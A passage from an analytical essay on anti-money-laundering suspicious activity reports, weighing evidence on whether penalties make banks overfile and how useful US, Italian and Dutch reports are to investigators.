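A report in the model is a bare "yes", but a real SAR contains details that an agency can use to decide which reports to read first. In the example with 20,000 reports, an agency that could rank them as well as the banks would pick out the same 1,000 that the strict threshold produced. It would find the same 300 crimes and have 19,000 other reports in reserve. With a cruder ranking, it might narrow the pile to 5,000 reports that contain 400 of the crimes. Reading a random 1,000 of those would then uncover 80 crimes, which is much better than 22 but still far from 300.

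Software can do some of this. *Anti-Money Laundering Alert Optimization Using Machine Learning with Graphs* (2021) describes a model that sorts a bank's alerts and removes most of the false ones before staff review them. However, that model uses the bank's own data. An agency sees only the part of that data that the bank chose to report, and a bank that files 20,000 reports out of caution will probably write less in each. But the agency may also know things that no bank does. *Privacy Technologies for Financial Intelligence* (2024) describes agencies that link reports, sanctions lists and criminal intelligence to particular people and companies. Such an agency could in principle rank reports better than the banks could.

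The assumption that agents investigate reports at random also doesn't fit an agent who already has a suspect and searches for the name. The loose threshold is better for her, because it gives a 90 per cent chance that a guilty suspect's alert led to a report, compared with 60 per cent under the strict one. Such searches are routine at the federal tax agency, whose criminal investigators checked 94 per cent of their cases against BSA data, according to the accounting firm Forvis Mazars (2026). But the loose threshold also puts 19,550 reports on innocent activity into the database, instead of 700. A match is then weak evidence of guilt by itself, though the account numbers in the report may still be what the agent needs.

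A strict threshold does the most harm when wrongdoing is spread across several firms. Suppose three banks each see something odd about the same customer, and each puts the probability of crime at 2 per cent. With a threshold of 10 per cent, none of them files. But if their clues are independent and the starting probability is 0.5 per cent, as in the invented example, the combined probability is about 25 per cent. Nobody can work that out unless each bank files a report that looks worthless on its own.

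Searching reports by name helps less when criminals split the laundering among several people. *A microeconomic foundation for optimal money laundering policies* models a core group of criminals that spreads its money over as many launderers as it can find. Three banks might then see three different customers, and a search for any one name would not connect them.

*Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate* (Ni, Zheng and Birge, 2026) starts from this problem of scattered information but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from Takáts. In its model, firms report too little because each pays for its own compliance while all of them share the benefit of catching criminals. The paper proposes crediting firms once the truth about a transaction is known, using a scoring rule under which a firm does best by reporting the probability it really believes. In simulations calibrated to the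 model, forcing firms to share everything achieved 56 per cent of the best possible welfare, barely more than the 54 per cent achieved with no sharing, while adding the scoring rule achieved 87 per cent. The paper's illustrations use synthetic transactions, so these percentages do not indicate how much a real system would gain.

The scoring rule would also deal with crying wolf, because an agency that received 20,000 reports, each with an honest probability attached, could sort them and start with the highest. Takáts's result depends on the bank being able to say only yes or no. Even without payments, adding a box to the form for the bank's estimate would help a little, although a frightened bank might be as reluctant to write "1 per cent" as it is to close the case.

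Cheap storage also weakens the case against overfiling, but only partly. An agency can keep reports it never reads for almost nothing, and an old report may become useful years later. The greater burdens are the work banks do to write the reports and the risk that the people named in them lose their accounts.

### Launderers who adapt and monitoring that regulators can see

Takáts treats the quality of the bank's signal as fixed, but launderers can partly control it by spending money to look ordinary. Rose and Jensen (2025), in *Transaction monitoring in search of professional money launderers*, model this and find that harsher criminal penalties may reduce the amount of laundering that banks detect, and that wealthy launderers may rarely be caught. In Takáts's model, this corresponds to a lower s, which raises the minimum fine that works and lowers the maximum, so the range between them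 narrows and may disappear.

He also assumes that a single fine must make the bank both monitor transfers and report the right ones. His problem arises because these aims conflict, but it may be easier to solve than this assumption makes it look. A regulator can often see whether a bank is monitoring, as TD's case showed. It could in principle punish a failure to monitor severely and an honest misjudgement about one customer lightly or not at all. The bank would then have to check its transactions but not report every one. This works only if compliance officers believe that regulators will treat the two failures differently, which is hard to believe when examiners rely partly on missed reports to build a case against a bank's compliance programme.

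The same is true of the assumption that nobody can reconstruct what the bank saw. An examiner who reads a bank's notes on a closed case can form some idea of how strong the signal was. If examiners reliably accepted reasonable decisions not to file, the bank would have no need to file on weak signals.

### What evidence could refute the model

A rise in the number of reports is weak evidence of defensive filing, because it could also mean more crime. If crime increases and thresholds stay the same, precision should hold steady or improve. The filing rule predicts that when penalties rise and crime does not, banks will file more reports, and the additional ones will be weaker than those they would have filed anyway. If the extra reports are as strong as the others, fear of fines did not produce them, or at least not by lowering the threshold.

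A fall in precision, the share of reports that are useful, would support the filing rule without showing that overfiling does any harm. *The Global Anti-Financial Crime System is Broken*, from the British think tank RUSI, cites an analysis of EU countries in which each further report added less to convictions as volumes grew. The same is true of the loose threshold in the invented example, which still puts more crimes in the database. Takáts makes the stronger claim that, beyond some point, more reports lead to fewer successful prosecutions in total. Testing that claim requires counting what investigators find as well as measuring precision.

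His model is also hard to refute with a single change in penalties, because it predicts that raising fines improves reporting when they start too low and worsens it when they start too high. *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) found that inspections led Italian banks to file more reports, and not only low-quality ones. That result would count against the model if the banks were already overfiling, but the model predicts it if they had been monitoring too little. A fair test needs either several levels of penalty or independent evidence of whether the banks were already overfiling.

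Gao and colleagues offer a rival explanation for high filing volumes. In their model, banks under pressure for profit adopt lax reporting policies, which attract criminals. If enough criminals come, a lax bank files more reports than a strict one, even though it lets more criminals through. Takáts's model predicts that the banks with most to fear from a fine will file most and that their reports will be mainly noise. Gao and colleagues instead expect the least profitable banks to file most, with reports that reflect real crime, and they found that higher volumes did go with a greater chance of later violations.

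Changes in the cost of filing allow a cleaner test, because they can happen while penalties stay the same. If AI agents make SARs much cheaper to file, the filing rule predicts a surge of mostly weak reports, and a filing fee would have the reverse effect. Takáts also predicts that if investigators work harder on unreported cases while fines stay the same, banks will file more. If the banks were already close to the upper limit, prosecutions should then stagnate or fall despite the extra effort. A steady rise in prosecutions under those conditions would be strong evidence against his theory.

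## Whether penalties and inspections make reports more numerous and less informative

The number of SARs that US banks and other deposit-takers file has risen more than thirteenfold since 2000. Either fear of penalties or an increase in crime could explain the rise, so researchers also need to measure the quality of the reports. They have tried several measures, and the answer depends heavily on which one they use.

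### US filings from 2000 to 2025

The figures up to 2007 in this table come from GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2009), and those for 2014 and 2019 from Gao and colleagues. Forvis Mazars reports FinCEN's counts for 2025 and the growth rates used to calculate the 2024 figures.

| Year | Banks and other deposit-takers | All filers |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 162,720 | 163,184 |
| 2002 | 273,823 | 281,373 |
| 2003 | 288,343 | 507,217 |
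| 2004 | 381,671 | 689,414 |
| 2005 | 522,655 | 919,230 |
| 2006 | 567,080 | 1,078,894 |
| 2007 | 649,176 | 1,250,439 |
| 2014 | about 840,000 | – |
| 2019 | over 1.1 million | – |
| 2024 | about 2.04 million | about 3.80 million |
| 2025 | about 2.19 million | about 4.11 million |

Gao and colleagues' totals must cover banks alone, although the paper does not say so, because filings from all institutions together had already passed 1.25 million in 2007. On these figures, banks' filings grew about 22 per cent a year up to 2007, 4 or 5 per cent a year from then until 2019, and about 12 per cent a year since.

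Another published total, about 4.8 million SARs for fiscal 2025 (October 2024 to September 2025), probably includes reports that the calendar-year count leaves out. According to Butler, FinCEN's published figures cover only original SARs. She puts the real volume about 20 per cent higher, because follow-up reports on continuing activity make up roughly 15 per cent of filings and corrected or amended reports another 5 per cent. A quarter of the 2024 count plus three-quarters of the 2025 count gives about 4.03 million original SARs for the fiscal year, and adding 20 per cent brings that to 4.84 million. This is close to the published total, but the percentages are rounded, and the fiscal-year total would have to be an exception to Butler's claim that FinCEN publishes only original SARs.

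The landscaper adds one SAR to the calendar-year series, however many follow-up reports the bank sends about his continued cash deposits. That series would not fall even if banks stopped sending follow-ups.

A few banks also account for much of the national total. The average community bank files fewer than one SAR a week, while the largest banks file more than 500 a day, so a change in one large bank's software or policy can noticeably shift the total. Filings can therefore rise sharply even if most compliance officers are no more fearful than before.

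### Crime, coverage, software and fear

Some of the growth in the total comes from new filers. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress and FinCEN required more kinds of firms to file. Money services businesses filed 5,723 SARs in 2002 and 209,512 in 2003, and this rise accounts for nine-tenths of that year's increase in the total. Wider coverage cannot explain the growth in filings by banks, though, because they have had to file since 1996.

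Fraud can explain part of the increase in reports, especially recently. Cheque fraud was the category that banks reported most often from 2022 to 2024. In 2025, wire fraud and the financial exploitation of elderly people each passed 2 per cent of banks' SARs, up from a usual 1.5 and 1 per cent respectively, and reports of cyber incidents rose by 30 per cent. But the most common categories that year were suspicion about the source of funds and transactions with no apparent lawful purpose, at about 9 per cent each. Both describe something the bank could not explain, so a bank that filed out of fear of penalties would use the same categories as one that had noticed something suspicious.

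To explain the growth in SAR filings between 2000 and 2007, GAO interviewed regulators, investigators, the five institutions that filed the most SARs and 15 others picked at random. The causes they named most often were automated monitoring, which picks up far more unusual activity than staff can, and a series of public enforcement actions in 2004 and 2005, which prompted other banks to look harder at their customers. Bank representatives also said they had filed some SARs they thought unnecessary so that examiners would not criticise them. Regulators and some investigators told GAO that there was no way to determine what share of the increase, if any, was defensive.

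The yearly figures fit the enforcement explanation only loosely. Banks' filings rose by 37 per cent in 2005, the first full year after the AmSouth settlement. That was about as much as FinCEN had forecast, and the slowdown came in 2006. But filings had also risen by 35 per cent in 2002, before any of these cases, and by 32 per cent in 2004, although AmSouth did not settle until October of that year. Greater alertness after the 2001 attacks, which GAO's interviewees also mentioned, is a more likely cause of the 2002 rise.

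Automated monitoring software also explains part of the pattern poorly. SARs from small credit unions nearly doubled between 2005 and 2006, although mainly large institutions used such software. The regulators had issued their first joint examiners' manual in 2005, which suggests that examinations contributed more to the increase than software did, but better training could have had the same effect.

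Even if enforcement caused the whole increase, the extra reports could still be informative. A bank that examines its customers more closely after a rival is fined may find launderers it had been missing.

### Italian banks before and after an inspection

Gara and colleagues could check the quality of the extra reports because they had an official rating for each report and knew when each bank was inspected. They worked for the Bank of Italy and its financial intelligence unit, the UIF, which receives Italian banks' reports. Both carry out the inspections, so the researchers were assessing their employers' work.

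The authorities inspected 325 of the study's 736 banks during 2012 and 2013. For each inspected bank, the study measured the change in reports from the quarter before the inspection to the quarter after it, then subtracted the change over the same months at uninspected banks. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that influences all banks equally, such as a rise in crime. The study also weighted the uninspected banks to resemble the inspected ones in size, region, past reporting and earlier compliance.

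An inspection led a bank to file about 3.6 more reports a quarter, an increase of 18 per cent. It also raised the chance that the bank would file any reports in a quarter by about 8 percentage points. Most of the effect came from inspections that ended in action against the bank, ranging from a letter of reprimand to a proposed fine. Inspections without consequences had no clear effect on the number of reports. Larger banks reacted more strongly than smaller ones.

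The UIF uses an algorithm and its analysts' judgement to rate each report's risk from 0 to 5, and the study counted ratings of 3 or more as high. About 1.7 of the extra reports each quarter had high ratings and 1.6 had low ones, roughly the same mix as in the whole sample. Lower filing thresholds would have produced a larger share of low ratings. The share of high-rated reports rose by an estimated 3 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The p-value implies a 95 per cent range from a fall of about 2 points to a rise of about 9, so a large loss of quality is unlikely.

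The raw averages look less favourable. The share of the inspected banks' reports with high ratings fell from 55 per cent before an inspection to 47 per cent afterwards. However, a few very large filers dominate these averages, and the comparison ignores changes at other banks over the same months. The adjusted estimate deserves more weight, but the gap between it and the raw averages is a reason not to treat the result as settled.

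Italian banks must also give each report a risk rating from 1 to 5. These ratings resemble the estimates that a scoring rule would require from banks. They are also the closest any of these studies comes to a direct measure of defensive filing, since a bank might give a low rating to a report it doesn't believe in. Banks gave low ratings to about 35 per cent of their reports. After an inspection, they filed 17 per cent more reports that they rated high-risk and only 7 per cent more that they rated low-risk.

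On its face, this means inspections made banks file more reports they believed were worth filing. But the UIF's ratings did not improve alongside the banks' own. The paper suggests that the banks either had worked harder to find risky transactions and sincerely thought better of their reports, or only wanted to give that impression. A compliance officer who has just been reprimanded has an obvious reason to rate a report "4" when she would once have rated it "2".

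The authorities did not choose banks for inspection at random. The comparison therefore depends on the assumption that, after adjusting for measured differences, nothing else about the inspected banks would have changed their reporting. Reporting at the two groups of banks had followed similar trends before the inspections, which supports this assumption but does not prove it.

A bigger problem with applying the result to the United States is that the Italian banks started out filing so few reports. The typical bank filed two a quarter, so many may have been monitoring too little, and Takáts's model also predicts an improvement in that case. The study measures how an inspection, and perhaps a reprimand, affects banks with plenty of room to report more. It does not show how a bank that already files hundreds of reports a day responds when a competitor pays $3 billion in penalties.

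### Whether Italian bankers cry wolf

*Are Bankers “Crying Wolf”?* (dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues, 2022), a slightly earlier study of Italy, reached a gloomier conclusion. It covered the years after 2009, when Italy stopped relying on standard criteria for reports and told banks to judge the risk themselves. The change was meant to reduce useless reports.

Their model adds something that Takáts leaves out, which is how launderers respond to the banks' threshold. A report brings an expected sanction, S, even for an innocent customer. Laundering therefore pays only if the extra gain from it exceeds

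S × (chance of a report if guilty − chance of a report if innocent)

If banks report everybody or nobody, launderers and honest customers run the same risk of being reported, so reporting does not deter laundering. Deterrence is strongest at a threshold in between, where a guilty customer and an innocent one are equally likely to produce the evidence the bank sees. When laundering is uncommon, this threshold is lower than the one that minimizes total errors, because honest customers are so numerous that even a small error rate among them produces many false reports. In this model, a bank that maximizes deterrence therefore files more false reports than one that minimizes errors.

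Dalla Pellegrina and colleagues used provincial data from 2009 to 2012 to study whether Italian banks' reporting threshold had risen or fallen. They could not observe the threshold, so they estimated it from the number of reports relative to recorded crimes of the kinds that produce money to launder. By this estimate, the threshold fell every year. They also found that provinces with lower estimated thresholds had more reports relative to banking business. This is nearly circular, since the number of reports is used to estimate the threshold. They do not claim that the relationship is causal.

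Their evidence on quality is separate and comes from national figures on how many reports the UIF dismissed, meaning it did not think they concerned real laundering.

| Year | Dismissed, as a share of reports analysed | Reports not yet analysed, as a share of those received |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 7.5% | 7.7% |
| 2009 | 20.7% | 12.4% |
| 2010 | 13.1% | 27.9% |
| 2011 | 4.0% | 37.4% |
| 2012 | 5.4% | 7.5% |

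Dismissals nearly tripled in 2009, as the crying-wolf theory predicts, but then fell below their 2008 level even though banks kept filing more reports. The paper attributes the improvement to a new computer system that helped the UIF clear its backlog. This explains the right-hand column well, but it explains the fall in dismissals in the left-hand column less convincingly, because faster processing does not by itself make a report less likely to be dismissed. Dismissals may have fallen because banks needed a year or two to learn the new rules, a possibility the paper also raises.

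Penalties also did not change during the period in a way that would allow a comparison of more and less frightened banks. The authors attribute the lower thresholds to the lopsided penalties, but their data do not test that. They do not observe the launderers whom banks failed to report, so their conclusion that missed cases became rarer comes from the model.

The two Italian studies overlap in 2012, when their measures give very different results. The UIF dismissed about 5 per cent of the reports it analysed that year, but by the risk ratings that Gara and colleagues used, it considered about half of the banks' reports in 2012 and 2013 to be low-risk. Someone could therefore use the same agency's figures to argue either that Italian reports were excellent or that half of them were noise.

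### The United States and the Netherlands

*Attempts to Dodge Drowning in Data* (Unger and van Waarden, 2009) provides the comparison that most favours the case against heavy fines. The United States introduced the SAR, which is triggered by suspicion, in 1996. The Netherlands moved from mainly objective triggers towards a suspicion trigger in 2005. US filings then kept climbing, while Dutch filings fell from 3,102 per million inhabitants in 2005 to 1,532 in 2007, below the US rate of 2,152.

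The paper attributes the contrast mainly to sanctions and legal culture. It lists US penalties of $24 million to $80 million against four banks, including AmSouth. In the Netherlands, the maximum fine for not reporting was €150,000. Dutch prosecutors received 371 cases of non-reporting between 2002 and 2007 and settled three-quarters of them with fines of €175 to €11,250. Dutch regulators usually advised firms before punishing them, and had developed the new reporting criteria with the banks' trade association. US firms were used to adversarial regulators and expensive lawsuits, so they erred on the side of reporting.

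All this fits Takáts's model, but the fall in Dutch filings is weaker evidence than it looks. It excludes money transfers, which made up 88 per cent of all Dutch reports in 2007. With transfers included, reports rose from 172,873 in 2006 to 214,040 in 2007. Unger and van Waarden left them out because two big transfer companies had just come under the reporting duty and many of the sums were too small to count in the United States. The Netherlands had also raised an important threshold for banks from €10,000 to €15,000 in 2005, which would have cut filings even if banks had judged transactions as before.

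The study's first measure of quality was the share of reports that the Dutch intelligence unit classed as suspicious after its own checks. In 2007 this share was 48 per cent for banks, 22 per cent for money transfer businesses and 7 per cent for dealers in valuable goods such as cars and diamonds. The money transfers that the study excluded from its count therefore had a slightly higher share than all other reports, which averaged 19 per cent.

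This measure depends on the agency as well as the banks. The Dutch unit could match reports against police, tax and social security records, so it might have found reason for suspicion in a report where a less well-equipped agency would have found none. The paper gives these shares for 2007 only, so they cannot show that quality improved when filings fell.

They measured change over time by Dutch convictions for money laundering, which rose from 113 in 2004 to 427 in 2007. They put the Dutch conviction rate per head at more than five times the American rate, which was falling. However, the Netherlands had made laundering a separate crime only in 2001, so convictions would probably have risen in the following years regardless of what banks reported. The US figures cover only federal courts. SARs also help to convict people of fraud, tax evasion and drug offences, and the comparison leaves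 out those convictions.

The Dutch exception may not have lasted. DNB, the Dutch central bank, has since said that the number of unusual transactions banks report "has risen sharply", as banks worked harder to comply with the law and supervisors gained more powers. That would fit the idea that pressure increases filings, but the rise doesn't measure the quality of the additional reports.

### Banks under pressure for profit

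How strictly a bank reports depends on more than its fear of regulators. Evidence from US counties between 2013 and 2019 supports the rival theory of Gao and colleagues, in which lax banks attract criminals and so end up filing more SARs. Gao and colleagues had no data on individual banks' filings, so they estimated how profitable, well capitalised and exposed to competition the banks in each county were, and compared this with the number of laundering-related SARs per inhabitant.

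Counties where a few banks held most of the deposits had fewer SARs. An increase of one standard deviation in concentration was associated with roughly 11 to 16 per cent fewer. Bank profits were less strongly associated with filing. An increase of one standard deviation in banks' interest margins was associated with about 4 per cent fewer SARs, and the same increase in their return on assets with under 2 per cent fewer.

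These patterns could reflect local conditions, since a poor county might have both weak banks and more crime. The authors therefore looked at banks that received a windfall of deposits from the shale oil and gas boom, and studied their branches in states without a boom. In counties with more of these branches, SARs fell by 4 to 9 per cent for each standard deviation of exposure. Crime in those counties had no obvious connection with drilling elsewhere, so this is good evidence that banks' finances affect how many SARs they file. The results also held when the authors controlled for SARs from casinos and money services businesses, a rough guide to local crime.

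It is harder to show that laxity is the mechanism. Nobody observes the suspicious customers whom a bank chose not to report, so the paper infers them with a statistical model that combines SAR counts, profits and later penalties for laundering violations. In that model, when a bank's return on assets falls by a tenth of a percentage point, the bank becomes about 12 per cent less likely to report a suspicious transaction. The laxest banks serve about 30 per cent more criminal customers than the strictest. These estimates depend on the model's assumptions, including that criminals can tell lax banks from strict ones.

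Gao and colleagues also treat the link between high filing volumes and later violations as evidence against defensive filing, since SARs filed as protection should not go with more violations. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because investigations take years and a bank that knows regulators are investigating it has a strong reason to file more before the penalty becomes public. Defensive filing could therefore produce the same link.

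The study gives reason to think that underreporting is common enough to matter and that it gets worse when banks need money, which fits what TD Bank did with its flat compliance budget. But the study's data contain no measure of whether any SAR was useful, so it cannot show that the SARs those banks did file were good ones.

### How strong the case against liability is

The evidence that official pressure makes banks report more is fairly strong. The study of Italian inspections found this effect using a reasonable comparison group, and American bankers told GAO that pressure made them report more. The evidence that the extra reports are worse is weak. The study best able to detect a fall in quality did not find one. A comparison of two countries does suggest a fall, but the countries differed in their thresholds, agencies and criminal law as well as in their fines.

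US penalties may still make reports less informative. They are far larger than any the Italian or Dutch banks in these studies faced, and large US banks already file so many reports that these banks could well be past the point where more pressure helps. Bankers also admit to filing reports they think unnecessary. But none of these studies measured how many such reports there are, or compared the quality of US banks' SARs before and after a penalty.

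Some reports also can't be attributed to technology or liability alone, because software raises the alert and fear of liability makes the bank reluctant to close it. With older software, the bank would never have considered the landscaper, and without the fear, it would have closed the case. Even perfect data would not provide a single correct way to divide responsibility for that SAR between the two.

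The effect of crime is easier to separate out. Researchers could repeat the Italian study on US banks if FinCEN gave them ratings of individual SARs and the dates of examinations. They would compare banks that had just had a critical examination with similar banks that had not. Both groups would face the same fraudsters, so if the criticised banks filed more SARs and the additional ones were clearly weaker, liability would be the most likely cause.

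## How useful the reports are to investigators

Italian and Dutch officials rate or sort the reports that banks send them. FinCEN publishes no such ratings, so people arguing about the value of US reports rely on counts of what investigators do with them. The results range from one report in 100,000 being useful to nine in ten investigators being satisfied with the reports.

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing two uses of a report. Investigators can use a SAR as a lead to someone they were not looking for. They can also use it as part of a searchable record when they already have a name, as happened with the landscaper's SAR when the agent typed in the machinery dealer's name. A SAR database can be a poor source of leads and still work well for such searches.

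### Follow-up inquiries to banks

A bank usually learns that someone has read its SAR only when an investigator asks about it. The Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness*, a 2018 study of 19 member banks, counted those inquiries. In 2017 the banks had more than 14,000 people working on BSA compliance and spent about $2.4 billion on it. They reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed more than 640,000 SARs. Only some of the banks recorded inquiries from law enforcement, and at the median bank among these, 4 per cent of SARs drew one. For CTRs the average was 0.44 per cent.

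Investigators may have used some of the other 96 per cent of SARs without contacting the banks that filed them. In the landscaper's case, the agent asked his bank for documents, so the bank could count the SAR as a success. The bank would have heard nothing if she had instead copied the number of the account that received the wire and gone straight to the bank that held it, or if she had read the SAR and ruled the landscaper out. Inquiries can also come years after a report, and a study carried out in 2018 would miss most of the late ones.

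The count can also overstate how useful the reports are, because an agent may ask for the documents and find an innocent explanation, such as the sale of two trucks. So 4 per cent probably understates how often investigators use SARs, but it may not understate how often SARs help them. The institute is a lobby group and ran the study itself, using data from its members. The figures are also nine years old, and banks have roughly doubled their filings since.

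### Investigations that began with a report

Criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) publish the most detailed figures of any agency. The table shows their fiscal 2025 results, from the IRS's *Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) Metrics FY25* (2026).

| What the tax investigators counted | Share |
|---|---|
| Cases they searched against BSA data | 94.0% |
| New investigations whose main subject had any BSA filing | 88.6% |
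| New investigations whose main subject had a SAR | 79.7% |
| New investigations whose main subject had a CTR | 66.8% |
| New investigations that originated from any BSA filing | 11.7% |

Of the investigations in the bottom row, 89.3 per cent began with a SAR and 9.2 per cent with a CTR. So about 10 per cent of all new investigations began with a SAR and about 1 per cent with a CTR. The IRS's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) reports 2,792 new investigations, which means about 292 began with a SAR and 30 with a CTR. These are estimates, because the IRS does not state which total its percentages refer to. Another of its figures seems to imply a total nearer 2,560, in which case about 267 would have begun with a SAR.

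Critics have emphasised how small these numbers are. In *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Anthony (2026) compared an estimated 275 investigations with all the BSA reports filed in fiscal 2025 and called for an end to the act. He estimated the number because he thought the 2025 total was not yet available, although the IRS (2025) had released its annual report the previous December. His 275 is still a reasonable estimate of the number of cases started by SARs. But he presents it as the number started by all BSA reports, and he misreads the 11.7 per cent as the share started by SARs alone.

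The division has a bigger flaw. Three-quarters of the 28.7 million reports are CTRs, which don't depend on suspicion, so nobody expects most of them to start an investigation. Another 1.8 million are reports that people file on their own foreign accounts. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* lists 4.8 million SARs. Dividing that figure by the number of cases SARs started gives one investigation for every 16,400 SARs, compared with one for every 104,000 reports in Anthony's calculation.

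That is still a tiny fraction, but it covers only one of the 464 agencies that can use FinCEN's search tool. It also depends more on the number of agents than on the quality of the reports. The IRS has about 2,000 special agents. Even if all 2,792 of their new investigations had begun with a SAR, there would have been only one investigation for every 1,700 SARs filed. Several SARs may concern the same person, and some of the cases must have begun with SARs from earlier years.

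The share of investigations that start from a report is therefore a better guide than the share of reports that start an investigation. By that measure, SARs start one in ten new tax investigations, a modest but real contribution. Anthony's point that the share is falling is stronger. The tax investigators told GAO that BSA reports had started 13 per cent of their investigations in fiscal 2020 and 2021, compared with 11.7 per cent in 2025. Banks filed more SARs over that period, so the extra reports did not bring a matching rise in leads. The fall is small, though, and agents may have found more of their cases elsewhere.

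Teams from federal, state and local agencies cover all 94 federal judicial districts and meet regularly, monthly by one account, to review SARs from their area and assign the promising ones. Most leads from SARs therefore do not depend on an agent finding one by chance. According to the IRS (2026), these teams seized assets worth $385.4 million between fiscal 2023 and 2025. Large numbers of weak reports hurt these teams most, because they have to decide what to read without a name to search for.

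### Investigations in which a report turned up

In nearly 80 per cent of the tax investigators' new cases, the main subject had at least one SAR. The IRS says only that these SARs were "associated with" the subject, which leaves open whether they concerned the crime under investigation, whether an agent used them, and whether the bank filed them before the investigation began. A bank that receives a subpoena about a customer has good reason to review the account and file a SAR, so some investigations must lead to SARs rather than result from them.

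The figure would mean more with a comparison group, and the Bank Policy Institute's study provides a rough one. Its members considered about 2.36 million customers high-risk, and the median bank filed SARs on roughly 6 per cent of its high-risk customers in 2017. That percentage is low partly because it covers one bank in one year, whereas the tax investigators can search reports from every bank over many years. Even so, the gap between 6 and 80 per cent is wide enough to suggest that SARs cluster around people who turn out to interest investigators.

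The 66.8 per cent with a CTR is harder to interpret, because many people who cheat on their taxes run businesses that take cash, and so do many who don't. The share of cases with a BSA filing on the main subject also varies by crime. Over fiscal 2023 to 2025, it was 99 per cent for refund fraud but only 63 per cent for employment tax cases.

The IRS also reports a 98 per cent conviction rate for cases with BSA filings. Its rate for all cases in 2025 was 89 per cent. Neither rate shows that a SAR made a conviction more likely. Nearly nine in ten cases have a filing, so if the IRS had calculated both rates in the same way, most cases without a filing must have ended without a conviction. It is more likely that the IRS calculated the two rates differently.

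The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) finds matches less often. FinCEN gives the share of the bureau's active investigations with links to a SAR or CTR:

| FBI programme | Active investigations linked to a SAR or CTR |
|---|---|
| Organised crime and drugs | 47.6% |
| Complex financial crime | 38.8% |
| Transnational organised crime and foreign terrorist organisations | 32.8% |
| Public corruption | 27.4% |
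| International terrorism | 15.1% |

FinCEN does not explain what counts as a link, so differing definitions may account for part of the gap between the FBI and the tax investigators. But even in the FBI's financial crime programme, fewer than two in five investigations had such a link. The tax figures probably show the reports at their most useful, because tax investigators specialise in following money. FinCEN also reports that the FBI arrested 5,957 people "tied to BSA Reports" in the year, but does not say how many of those cases began with a report.

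### Searches of the database

Authorized users searched BSA data more than 63.9 million times in fiscal 2025, according to FinCEN. Of these searches, 2.52 million went through FinCEN's search tool. The other 61.38 million took place inside a few federal agencies that have the data in their own systems.

People probably did not type most of these searches. The tax investigators alone made 3.9 million, or nearly eight per special agent per working day. FBI officials told GAO in 2020 that their software analyses every BSA report, and that each month it also checks the database against open cases and emails any matches to the agents. This is a sensible way to use a large database, but a search that finds nothing adds as much to the total as one that helps solve a case. Similarly, investigators checked 94 per cent of tax cases against BSA data, which shows that the check is routine, not that it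 usually helps.

Sources disagree about how many SARs anyone reads. FinCEN's director said in December 2019 that law enforcement had reviewed at least 60 per cent of them. People who spoke to BuzzFeed News for an investigation based partly on a large trove of SARs claimed that most are never read. Both could be true, depending on what "reviewed" means. FinCEN's system records whether a user has viewed or downloaded a report, and according to GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), a user can download up to 5,000 at a time. An agent who downloads a month of SARs and reads 50 may therefore be counted as having reviewed them all.

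### What investigators think of the reports

The best evidence of what investigators think of the reports is GAO's 2020 survey of 5,257 investigators, analysts and prosecutors at six federal agencies, about 57 per cent of whom responded. GAO estimated that 72 per cent of those who conducted investigations between 2015 and 2018 had used BSA reports to do so. The figure was 59 per cent for starting an investigation and 44 per cent for prosecutions, although prosecutors often do not know that a SAR led to their evidence. Among those who used reports to start investigations, 93 per cent had at least occasionally found one that pointed to a possible new subject. "Occasionally" may mean once in four years, so this does not show that they found many leads.

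FinCEN's own survey for fiscal 2025 produced higher numbers. Of the roughly 1,400 users of its search tool who responded, 91 per cent considered the data valuable, 90 per cent said it had helped to identify new leads, and 86 per cent said they had used it to open an investigation or examination. According to a footnote, response rates were below 80 per cent and nobody had analysed whether the people who answered differed from those who did not. Earlier rates were much lower than 80 per cent. GAO found in 2024 that only 2 to 10 per cent of recipients had answered FinCEN's surveys from 2018 to 2022. FinCEN has since redesigned the survey and asked its contractor for the missing analysis. Until that is done, the 91 per cent may be high only because users who like the database were more likely to respond.

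Anthony fairly objects that investigators will always approve of free information. His other objection is weaker, because the two figures he considers contradictory can both be true: 86 per cent had opened a case with the data, and 12 per cent of tax investigations began with a report. If every agent had opened one in twenty of their cases from a SAR, all of them could truthfully say they had used one to open a case, yet SARs would have started only 5 per cent of cases.

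### Why agencies cannot trace a report to a conviction

Congress tried to settle these arguments with a 2021 law. The law required the Department of Justice to report every year on how often BSA reports led to subpoenas, arrests and convictions, and on how long reports stayed in the database before anyone used them. It also required FinCEN, as far as practicable, to tell individual banks which SARs had proved useful.

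The department's first report, in January 2022, contained none of the new statistics. When GAO looked into the reasons that year, officials said they might read more than 100 BSA reports in one investigation, with one report leading to the next and only some useful. Their case systems do not record where each piece of evidence came from. Prosecutors avoid mentioning SARs in court papers because the reports are confidential, so court records don't show when they were used either. No law or regulation defines what it means to "use" a report.

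FinCEN's awards for successful investigations show how hard it would be to measure what each report contributed. In fiscal 2025, agencies nominated 37 cases that had produced 96 convictions. They had reviewed 16,172 BSA reports in those cases, or about 440 per case. To measure each report's contribution, somebody would have to go back through every file and judge what the agents would have done without that report.

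Agencies can keep simpler records, though. The tax investigators track which cases began with a report. The Secret Service counted 313 investigations that used BSA reports in 2020 and 275 in 2021, and told GAO that it could have identified their outcomes. The Department of Justice left both agencies' data out of its report because it had no procedure for following up on its requests for data.

By 2024 GAO had found that there were no government-wide figures on the outcomes of money-laundering investigations, whether or not they had used a SAR. It recommended that the Justice Department develop a method for producing them. The department planned to build on the data system of its organised crime and drug task forces, but it closed the task forces in 2025, and GAO still lists the recommendation as open.

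Banks therefore hear very little about what happens to their reports. FinCEN publishes advisories, gives awards and meets with selected institutions, but its officials told GAO in 2022 that they lacked the resources to give every filer individual feedback. Programmes such as the one the IRS (2025) announced in March 2025 are meant to help. Without feedback, the landscaper's compliance officer learns what examiners think of her decisions but almost nothing about what investigators think of her SARs. Even if she could stop sending useless reports without risking a penalty, she would not know which ones they were.

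### What access logs show about currency reports

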